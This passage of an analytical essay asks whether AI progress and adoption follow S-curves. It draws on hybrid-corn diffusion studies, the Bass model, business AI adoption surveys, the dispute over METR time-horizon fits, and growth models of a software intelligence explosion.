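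The historical record weakens the sceptical argument more than the opposing one. Piston aircraft and processor clock speeds did level off, but aviation and computing kept improving for decades. A sceptic who applies these precedents to AI has to argue that no successor to today's methods will arrive in time, or that people will stop paying for one.

In the late 1970s, experts thought optical lithography would stop improving at a line width more than thirty times wider than what it later printed. That mistake should make people hesitate before declaring that language models are close to a physical or mathematical limit. But the industry also repeatedly expected new methods within a few years, and they came late or never came. People should be just as hesitant about forecasts that rely on a new approach to AI appearing just as the current one runs out.

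## Did past technologies spread along S-curves, and is AI doing so?

S-curves describe how technologies spread much better than how they improve. One reason is that the share of people who use a technology cannot pass 100%, so its growth must eventually slow. The pattern is weaker when researchers measure how much people use a technology instead of how many people have it, and this difference matters a great deal for AI.

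### Hybrid corn

The classic study is by the economist Zvi Griliches. Breeders make hybrid corn by inbreeding separate lines of the plant for years and then crossing them, which produces a more vigorous crop. For his dissertation, *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), he took the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed each year in 31 American states and 132 smaller districts. He fitted a logistic curve to each:

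P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P is the share of acreage, K is the ceiling, t is time in years, b sets how fast the curve rises, and a sets how early it begins. Griliches chose each ceiling by eye, trying different values on special graph paper until the points formed a straight line. He then calculated a and b by least squares, leaving out years when the share was less than 5% or more than 95% of the ceiling.

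| State | Year hybrids reached 10% of the ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling (share of acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 10 | 65% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 13 | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 10 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 9 | 80% |

The curves fitted very well, but Griliches advised taking the measures of fit "with a grain of salt", partly because he had excluded the extreme values. He used the curves only to summarise the data. He was interested in why they differed, and he attributed much of the difference to profit.

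Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each area. Seed companies started in areas that grew a lot of corn, so farmers in Iowa could buy good hybrids about a decade before farmers in Georgia. Profit also affected how fast farmers switched. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) estimated that hybrids yielded 15–20% more almost everywhere. That added more bushels on good land than on poor land, and more money on a large farm than on a small one. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrid seed often did not pay, and its share settled at roughly 30–60%.

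Even in this case the ceilings were uncertain. In 1957 Griliches put them at 53–60% in Louisiana, Mississippi and South Carolina. In 1960 he expected the South to settle at about 70–80%, and he wrote that a ceiling would change if better hybrids became available.

The economic historian Richard Sutch accepts the S-curve but disputes the explanation for it. In *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn* (Sutch, 2008), he agrees that hybrids yielded more in nearly every Iowa field trial, but denies that they were clearly more profitable in 1936. He attributes the early adoption to a publicity campaign by the Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the largest hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. More farmers then adopted hybrids because one hybrid survived the droughts of 1934 and 1936 well. Profit, publicity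 and drought could all produce the same S-curve, so the cause cannot be inferred from its shape.

### The Bass model

In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, proposed a model of how buyers influence one another:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought the product, so 1 − F is the share who have not. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people buy for reasons unrelated to other buyers, such as advertising. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much each additional buyer encourages others to buy. If p is zero, the formula becomes the logistic equation with a ceiling of 100%. If q is zero, the curve has no slow start and is steepest on the first day.

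*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing notes, gives published averages of 0.0007–0.03 for p and 0.38–0.5 for q. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.4, people who don't have the product buy it at a rate of 3% a year at first, and at 23% once half of the eventual buyers have it. Sales peak after about six years. If p is 0.001 and q, which measures how much people imitate each other, stays the same, sales peak after about fifteen years.

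*A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) tested the Bass model on eleven consumer durables and reported that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. But the model assumes that everyone in the target group will eventually buy, so the levelling-off is built in. It also counts only first purchases, so a household that watches its new television for an hour a week counts the same as one that watches all day.

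### Measuring how much people use a technology

In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) tried to measure how much people used each technology. Their data covered about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. For example, they counted bank card payments per person instead of the share of people with a card, and measured aviation by the distance flown per person. They then fitted a logistic curve to each of 5,700 pairs of a technology and a country, and judged the fit poor for 3,507 of them (62%).

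| Why the logistic curve failed | Combinations |
|---|---|
| The data had too little curvature to fit one | 1,319 |
| Use per person fell, although nothing better had replaced the technology | 462 |
| The curve implied an impossibly early start, often before the invention | 224 |
| The curve implied an implausibly late start | 331 |
| The ceiling kept moving | 1,171 |

The last row is the most debatable. Comin and colleagues listed technologies whose ceilings seemed likely to move, such as cars, electricity and mobile phones, and counted all 1,171 remaining cases involving them as failures without testing each one. Without that row, the failure rate is 41%. Some of the other failures may be S-curves at an early stage.

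Still, a 41% failure rate is high for a supposed law. The exceptions make sense, because a family can buy a second car and a passenger can fly more often. Modern crop varieties, which Comin and colleagues measured as a share of farmland, did spread along a rough S-curve. But even a good fit can be weak evidence of an S-curve. When the researchers could fit a logistic curve at all, it accounted for more than 90% of the variation in 92% of cases, mainly because both the curve and the data were rising.

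Later work found more regular patterns of adoption. Stokey (2018) summarises a study by Comin and Martí Mestieri in which each technology had a typical curve shared by all countries, although some countries started later than others. Adoption can therefore follow a regular pattern even if the curve isn't logistic.

### How many businesses use AI

Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) gives the survey's totals for all businesses, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks them down by business size. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with one by the consulting firm McKinsey and with payment data from the finance company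 Ramp. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives.

| Source | Businesses covered | What counts as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | All American employers | Any business function, last two weeks | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, October 2026 release | American employers with 250 or more staff | Any business function, last two weeks | 40.7% |
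| Ramp, September 2026 | Over 85,000 American businesses in its payment data | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use, according to executives | 69% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Employers of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

McKinsey's figure is high partly because 36% of its respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, and large firms use AI more. Weighting firms by number of employees has a similar effect. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, the share of firms using AI was 18% when every firm counted equally and 32% when they were weighted this way.

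Measured adoption depends just as much on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. By that definition, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, as Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment*. The Bureau then asked about AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to uses that the old question missed, such as marketing and administration. Joining the two series would therefore show a sudden acceleration that did not happen.

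### Is adoption slowing?

Some figures have seemed to show a slowdown. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart, based on the Census survey, in which AI use by large companies was falling. Willison's November 2026 update of the chart showed that use had risen steadily since February among firms of every size. The overall share of firms using AI also changed little for a time, staying between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. This was slightly below the more than 20% that had expected to use AI in the first half of the year (Federal Reserve, 2026). The share then rose by more than four percentage points in five months.

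The Ramp data show no slowdown either. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes a steady rise since the jump that followed ChatGPT's launch.

Griliches's method gives a rough idea of the pace. Under the new question, the Census share rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% about eleven months later. If the ceiling is 100%, AI is spreading at a speed of b = 0.5, about as fast as hybrid corn did in Georgia and half as fast as in Iowa. The yearly gain would keep growing until the end of 2028, and the share would pass 90% in about 2033. But two data points are too few to determine the ceiling. A ceiling of 50% fits them equally well, and would mean that adoption is growing at its fastest now and will be nearly flat by 2030.

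In the Real-Time Population Survey, a major American source on individuals, the share of working-age adults using generative AI rose from about 45% in August 2024 to about 55% a year later. Daily use at work rose much less, and by February 2026 analysts at the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) were calling it "unexpectedly stable". Adoption can therefore look different even within one survey, depending on whether we count users or measure how much they use AI. Similarly, more than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

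Spending on AI, by contrast, seems to be accelerating. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to rise eightfold in a year. The acceleration may not last, because much of it came from Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI and becoming a larger part of the total. But revenue was growing much faster than the share of businesses using AI, which suggests that existing customers were paying for much more of it.

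### The Citadel Securities argument

"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a viral essay by Citrini Research and Alap Shah, describes a scenario in which AI replaces white-collar workers so quickly that by June 2028 American unemployment reaches 10.2% and the stock market has fallen 38% (Fortune, 2026). Citadel Securities replied that technologies have historically spread along S-curves. Adoption speeds up as costs fall, then slows because reorganising a company is expensive, regulators step in and the remaining users have less to gain. It compared generative AI with personal computers and the internet, and expected AI adoption to level off similarly.

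It also argued that people confuse AI's potential to improve itself with the speed at which businesses will use it: "Recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." Narayanan and Kapoor draw much the same distinction, which would hold even during an intelligence explosion.

The appeal to history is weaker. Citadel Securities itself says that the intensity of use matters more for jobs than the number of users, but Comin and colleagues found that intensity often doesn't follow an S-curve. An S-curve can also be very steep in the middle. In Iowa, hybrid corn went from 6% of acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Comin and colleagues also found that lagging countries caught up with the leaders nearly three times as fast for technologies invented after 1925 as for earlier ones, so AI may spread faster than the history of computers suggests.

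Citadel Securities makes a better argument about cost. Automating more work takes more computing power, which pushes up its price. Once computing costs more than a human worker for a given task, companies will stop replacing people on that task. This limit may be distant. Todd estimates that a leading AI chip rents for about $2 an hour and can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, or 20 cents an hour per worker. A typical American white-collar worker costs about $50 an hour, so the price of computing could rise 250-fold before an AI worker cost as much.

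That comparison makes AI look better than it is, because a model at GPT-5's level cannot do most whole jobs. In a follow-up note in *The Economics of Intelligence*, Flight (2026) argues that the computing power needed rises with the square of a task's complexity. If he is right, work ten times as complex would need a hundred times as much computing power, and the 250-fold gap would shrink to 2.5-fold. Todd also reports that chip rental prices rose 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. The pressure on prices is therefore real, but nobody knows how much adoption it will prevent.

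### Confusing adoption with ability

A technology can keep improving after its adoption levels off, so a flat adoption curve is not evidence that the technology has stopped improving. By 1943, 99.5% of Iowa's corn acreage was hybrid and adoption had levelled off, but the hybrids kept improving for more than four decades. Sutch describes trials in which researchers planted 41 varieties introduced between 1934 and 1989 in adjacent fields in central Iowa. Yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels per acre with each later year of introduction.

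Some AI sceptics confuse the spread of a technology with improvement in the technology itself. Mukunda, for example, uses the growth of air travel as a precedent when arguing that AI is likely to hit a ceiling, but passenger numbers measure how much people fly and are weak evidence of how good aircraft are.

People who expect rapid change often make the reverse mistake. The Citrini scenario goes from fast-improving AI to mass unemployment within about two years, which leaves companies too little time to reorganise. So far, firms report small effects. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, and they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Tabarrok notes that 95.7% of firms in the Census survey reported no effect on their total employment over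 the previous six months. AI models improved greatly over the period these answers cover. The answers may be out of date by now, but they show that AI's abilities can rise quickly for several years before most businesses notice much effect.

Todd makes a milder version of the same mistake when he calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" of AI progress. Customers pay more when models improve, but also when they find new uses for the models they already have.

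Adoption and ability affect each other. A more capable model can do work that earlier ones could not, which raises the ceiling on adoption, just as a better hybrid crop could make poorer land worth planting. Revenue also pays for the next model, so ability would probably improve more slowly if revenue stopped growing. But revenue could keep growing after the number of users leveled off, as long as existing users kept buying more.

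## Can a levelling-off be seen before it happens?

It is hard to tell whether AI will level off soon by fitting an S-curve to its progress so far, because the early part of an S-curve contains very little information about the ceiling. Forecasters who have fitted S-curves in other fields have often predicted a levelling-off that did not come, though some who assumed exponential growth were also badly wrong.

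### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Suppose two quantities follow logistic curves that start at 1 with the same growth rate, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000. The table compares them with an exponential that has the same starting value and growth rate.

| Exponential | Logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 | Logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
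| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |

When the exponential reaches 10, the two logistic curves differ by only 8%, although one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. When it reaches 100, the lower curve is halfway to its ceiling, and the other curve is still less than twice as high.

Real measurements also contain errors. METR (2026) says the error bars on its time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. With errors that large, one measurement could not reliably distinguish 50 from 91, let alone 9.2 from 9.9. Taking more measurements helps only to a limited extent, because the growth rate is uncertain too. If the curve with the higher ceiling grew just 3% more slowly, it would also be at 9.2 when the exponential reached 10. METR's original estimate of the growth rate was uncertain by almost a fifth.

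*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains more generally that early data are informative about the growth rate but nearly useless for estimating the ceiling. After the inflection point, new data help to estimate the ceiling but add little information about the original growth rate.

Even perfect data may not be enough to predict the ceiling, because a real process need not follow the logistic equation. It may grow at a constant rate until it is halfway to its ceiling and only then start to slow. Before the halfway point, no one could work out the ceiling, even from infinitely many error-free measurements. Fitting a logistic curve would still produce an estimate, but it would come from the choice of formula.

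Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted logistic curves to the number of cases as it spread. Until the real inflection point arrived, the fitted one tended to stay close to the date of the forecast. They found the same pattern in published forecasts. A paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October, with about 14 million infections worldwide in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. So we should be suspicious when a fitted S-curve puts the inflection point close to the present, because the method tends to do that whether or not growth is slowing.

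### The dispute over METR's time horizons

The main dispute about whether AI progress is already starting to level off concerns METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* covered 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a time horizon of 2 seconds, to o3 in 2025. METR fitted an exponential trend, using a straight line through the logarithms of the time horizons, and found a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Extending this trend gave a time horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

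METR also tried a straight line in ordinary time and a hyperbolic curve, but both fitted poorly. It decided against a logistic curve because its early part looks so much like an exponential. With no sign of a slowdown, METR thought it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania challenged this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 frontier models, the latest released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so by their estimate the fastest growth was already over. Its mean squared error was 27.4, compared with 339.9 for METR's exponential. If the time horizons are in minutes, as in METR's data, the logistic curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

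#### Minutes or doublings

This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because it scores both curves by their error in raw time. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise that error, while METR minimised the error in logarithms, so the scoring favours Ge and colleagues. The choice between raw time and logarithms also changes how much each model counts, as two hypothetical errors show.

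| Error | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's time horizon 10% too long (151 minutes instead of 137) | 190 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2's time horizon 90 times too long (3 minutes instead of 2 seconds) | 9 | 42 |

When the logistic curve is fitted to raw times, a small error on GPT-5 counts about twenty times as much as an enormous error on GPT-2, so the curve depends almost entirely on the last few models. Fitting to the logarithms of the times instead makes every doubling count equally, whether it is from 2 to 4 seconds or from 2 to 4 hours.

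Fitting the curve to the logarithm of the time horizon is better than fitting it to raw time, because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the time horizon. The longest time horizons therefore have the largest errors in minutes, yet minimising the error in raw time gives them the most weight. Emphasising recent models has some merit if we want to know whether progress is slowing now, but we can do that with logarithms too, by giving those models extra weight.

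Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different goals make the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves on the same data they had used to fit them. A logistic curve has three adjustable numbers and an exponential has two, so the logistic curve can fit past data closely more easily.

#### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason why exponential growth might be about to end. They split a model's ability into two parts. Base ability comes from training on more data with larger models, and reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem before answering. The two parts multiply each other:

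time horizon = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

The constants c₁ and c₂ set how much each part contributes, and models without reasoning training score zero for reasoning. When each part follows its own S-curve, the fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability was approaching its limit when reasoning arrived and kept the total growing.

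They support this with a theorem about S-curves that multiply each other:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, k is the number of curves, and α is the gap between one inflection point and the next, which must be at least 2. Well before its inflection point, each curve grows exponentially at a rate of 1, so together they grow at a rate of k. Once a curve has levelled off, it adds almost nothing to growth, so the total growth rate falls from k to k − 1, then k − 2, and so on, until the last curve levels off and growth stops.

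With ten curves, the growth rate falls by only a tenth when the first one levels off, which would be very hard to notice in data as noisy as METR's. A product of S-curves can therefore look exponential for a long time even though it has a ceiling. With only two curves, the growth rate halves when the first one levels off, which should be easier to see.

However, the growth rate in the theorem can only fall, and METR found signs that growth had become faster in 2024. To match that, a new curve has to join partway through, as reasoning does in the fitted model, and another could join later. The theorem shows what happens if no more arrive, but it is no reason to think that none will. Ge and colleagues say that curve-fitting cannot settle whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that this is a question for people who know the field. The same difficulty arises with generations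 of technology in aviation or chipmaking.

#### What the next models showed

Ge and colleagues wrote that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to provide a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible, but they also made the much stronger claim that the data did "not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons". The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

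The paper does not give the ceiling of its single logistic curve, but we can estimate it. METR measured a time horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and about 137 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. A curve that fits both passes through roughly two hours in early June, at its inflection point. A logistic curve's inflection point is halfway to its ceiling, so the ceiling must be about four hours.

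In December 2025, METR published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes, already above that ceiling. It was not among the 15 models, but its confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so including it would not have settled whether the ceiling was right. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate for that model, about 12 hours, was very uncertain, but the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

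So the single S-curve failed almost immediately. The version with separate curves for base and reasoning ability is harder to judge, because it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens only afterwards. METR's chart stopped in May 2026, when the models had become too good for its tasks, so it has no data from the period when this forecast differs from the exponential. Other evidence counts against the forecast, including that autumn's mathematical results and the rapid improvement that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November.

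*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) compared four possible paths for AI ability: one with steady exponential growth in time horizons, two in which that growth could speed up, and one with a ceiling. All four fitted METR's data about equally well, but their forecasts were very different. On average, the time horizon reached one month in September 2028 with exponential growth and in November 2027 on the fastest path, while on the path with a ceiling it almost never reached one month.

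The growth rate is much less in doubt. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times, such as those from tasks that few people had attempted. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though the time horizons changed by more than a factor of two in some. Going by Sandberg and colleagues, we would expect a stable estimate of the growth rate early in an S-curve, but we would also expect one if no ceiling were near.

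### Bends predicted too early and too late

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander ranks the forecast by Ge and colleagues first and solar power second in a list of S-curves that people saw too early. For many years, the International Energy Agency projected in its annual *World Energy Outlook* that yearly installations of solar panels would level off almost at once. Instead, they rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 400 in 2023.

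The agency describes these projections as scenarios based on existing and announced policies, so they were not quite forecasts. That may explain the error, since governments rarely announce support for solar power decades ahead. The scenarios also underestimated how quickly demand would grow as panels became cheaper.

The third item on Alexander's list is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly projected that the decline was about to slow down, but in many countries it continued. In South Korea, the rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, before rising slightly. Forecasters had good reason to expect the decline to end at some point, since a birth rate cannot fall below zero. They also knew that very low birth rates had partly recovered in some European countries, but they could not tell from either fact when South Korea's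 decline would end.

Alexander chose these examples because they are embarrassing, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. People have made the opposite mistake too. American electricity use doubled roughly every ten years from the end of the Second World War until the early 1970s, and utilities ordered power stations expecting this to continue. After the oil crisis of 1973, use rose by only about a quarter in the next ten years, and utilities cancelled more than a hundred nuclear reactors. For much of that decade, the industry's forecasters kept predicting a return to rapid growth and had to lower their forecasts year after year, the reverse of the energy agency's error with solar power.

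There may be a similar failure in AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons, meaning the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, with data from inside AI companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for its research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap arises because METR's tasks are tidier than real research, and models have always done worse on messy tasks. If the ratio stayed constant, the doubling time would be unchanged. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This slower growth is better evidence against the extrapolations, although four months is a short period.

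Forecasters have occasionally predicted a bend correctly. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that American oil production would peak around 1970, and it did. He had separate estimates of how much oil was in the ground, so he did not have to infer the ceiling from the shape of the curve. Even so, he also predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but it kept rising. In the United States, new drilling methods made more of the oil recoverable, and production passed its 1970 record in 2018.

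In AI, the nearest equivalent to counting barrels is to estimate how long the causes of progress can last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, did this when time horizons seemed to be growing tenfold a year. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Companies can quickly multiply a small share by moving money from other kinds of training, but once the share is large, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total. People can check this forecast because it has a stated cause and an approximate date. But it is a forecast of slower exponential growth and includes no estimate of a ceiling.

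### Expecting a trend to last as long as it already has

Alexander suggests that people who have no model of AI progress fall back on Lindy's law and expect the trend to last about as long as it already has. He dates the current trend in AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that it will end within two years.

The calculation assumes we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. A seven-year-old trend will end within two years only if it is already at least seven ninths of the way through. Two ninths of random moments come that late, so the chance is 22%. More generally, a trend that has lasted T years has a chance of T/(T + t) of lasting at least another t years. The median remaining life is therefore T. The average is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of enormously long trends.

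The answer depends heavily on the start date.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of ending within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956: the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name | 70 years | 3% | 7% |
| 2012: deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition | 14 years | 13% | 26% |
| 2019: GPT-2 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| 2022: ChatGPT | 4 years | 33% | 56% |
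| 2024: the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 71% |

All of these dates are defensible. Alexander calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary, and he also says that we should count from when the trend last changed shape. If growth in time horizons sped up in 2024, as METR suspected, his rule gives a 50% chance of another change within two years. That change could be a further acceleration, so the chance that AI will level off in that time is lower than 50%.

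The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. People start writing about a trend when it becomes dramatic, which on an S-curve is likely to be near the steep middle. The rule would have failed badly for world population. In 1960 von Foerster's hyperbolic formula fitted almost two thousand years of estimates, so the rule would have given the trend about a 0.5% chance of ending within ten years, but the growth rate peaked in that decade.

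One failure does not refute a rule that only gives probabilities, and Alexander's rule is still useful against someone who is certain that AI will level off next year. If we know nothing else, a trend that has lasted several years probably won't end in the next few months. But the rule cannot support a figure as exact as 22%, and we do know other things about AI, such as how fast spending on chips has been growing.

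### Whether the scale is even

All these forecasts assume that the vertical axis measures something meaningful, which Lewis (2026) doubts in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. The same progress can look like a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index and an exponential in METR's time horizons, and Lewis argues that we have no theory of intelligence to tell us which scale is right.

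Changing the scale of a plot can remove an S-curve's inflection point. The logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted has an inflection point in June 2025 if we plot time horizons in minutes. If we plot the same curve in doublings, it has none, because the growth rate falls from the start.

METR's scale has the advantage of meaningful units, but a tenfold increase in the time people need for a task may not correspond to the same increase in difficulty for AI everywhere on the scale. In October 2026, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI mainly from which systems had solved it, then compared this with the time people needed.

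Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans needed, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch mainly affects estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4, which have time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, but the two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

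Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons grew exponentially. They also scored each system's ability directly from its results across all the tasks, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's chart almost exactly. So the flat stretch does not undermine the overall trend, but it does make short-term changes harder to interpret, because a burst of growth in time horizons may only mean that models were crossing an easy part of the scale.

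The scale could also be uneven above 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. Cotra suggests this could happen because most projects that take a person a month or a year can be divided into pieces that take a few weeks or less. If that is true, an AI that can do two-week tasks might also manage many year-long projects. Its time horizon would then jump after a small improvement in ability, and the chart would look like an intelligence explosion. If longer tasks instead became much harder, perhaps because someone has to keep the whole project in mind, time horizons could stall while ability kept improving at the same pace, and the chart would look like the top of an S-curve.

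## What the intelligence explosion argument needs in order to work

Past progress alone can't show whether an intelligence explosion will happen, so the case for one depends on a model of what causes progress. Good's original argument, that machines able to design better machines would cause an explosion, didn't account for how hard each improvement would be to find. Recent versions do, using an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why economic growth had stayed roughly steady while the number of researchers multiplied.

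### The model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with it. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving the software. The model is:

growth rate of A = c × R^a × A^(−b)

The growth rate is a percentage per year, and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast, but a is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly good ideas run out. As the software improves, A^(−b) shrinks, so the same effort brings a smaller percentage gain.

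While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. With a new constant, the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(a − b)

The returns parameter, r, is a divided by b. If r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, ideas run out faster than the automated workforce grows, and each doubling takes longer. When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers use this relationship to estimate r.

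Each doubling of A multiplies the next doubling time by 2^(b − a). If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. All the doublings together then take 1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + … times as long as the first. This sum approaches about 15, so in the formula, A reaches infinity after about 15 times the first doubling time. If a is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, and A never reaches infinity.

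The table shows how long large improvements would take, in multiples of the first doubling time, with b at 0.5 throughout.

| Improvement in A | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 7.5 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 million times | 11 | 20 | 42 |
| 1 billion times | 13 | 30 | 98 |

If the first doubling took six months, a thousandfold improvement would take just under four years in the explosive case and seven years in the slowing one. Both would be extraordinarily fast, so whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1 makes little difference at first, though the difference becomes enormous later.

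The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but how sharply it speeds up also depends on a. If a were 1 and r were still 1.2, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, and the formula would reach infinity after about nine times the length of the first doubling, instead of fifteen.

### Adding a ceiling

The explosive case also ends as an S-curve once the model includes a ceiling, K. The simplest way to add one is with the bracket from Verhulst's logistic equation:

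growth rate of A = c × A^(a − b) × (1 − A/K)

With a at 0.6 and b at 0.5, the percentage growth rate of A rises until A reaches 9% of the ceiling, then falls towards zero. The amount A gains per year keeps rising until A reaches 52% of the ceiling.

Suppose the ceiling is a million times the starting level, or about 20 doublings away. Growth would speed up for the first 16 doublings, peak at just under three times its original rate, and slow down only over the last few. Despite the ceiling, someone living through this would see only acceleration for most of the climb.

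*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses a similar damping term, and its model also ends in a plateau. The paper adds that an explosion could stop short of the limits of intelligence itself, at the best that neural networks or silicon chips can do, or earlier still if the first system had a flaw that its successors inherited.

### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates come from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published in March 2025. They illustrate the argument with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month, where two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months and progress slows. If it takes three, they need a month and a half and progress speeds up. So an explosion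 is possible even if ideas keep getting harder to find, as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, Forethought cites an analysis that found a median improvement of 28% a year on problems with large datasets. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Forethought warns that this figure rests on questionable assumptions.

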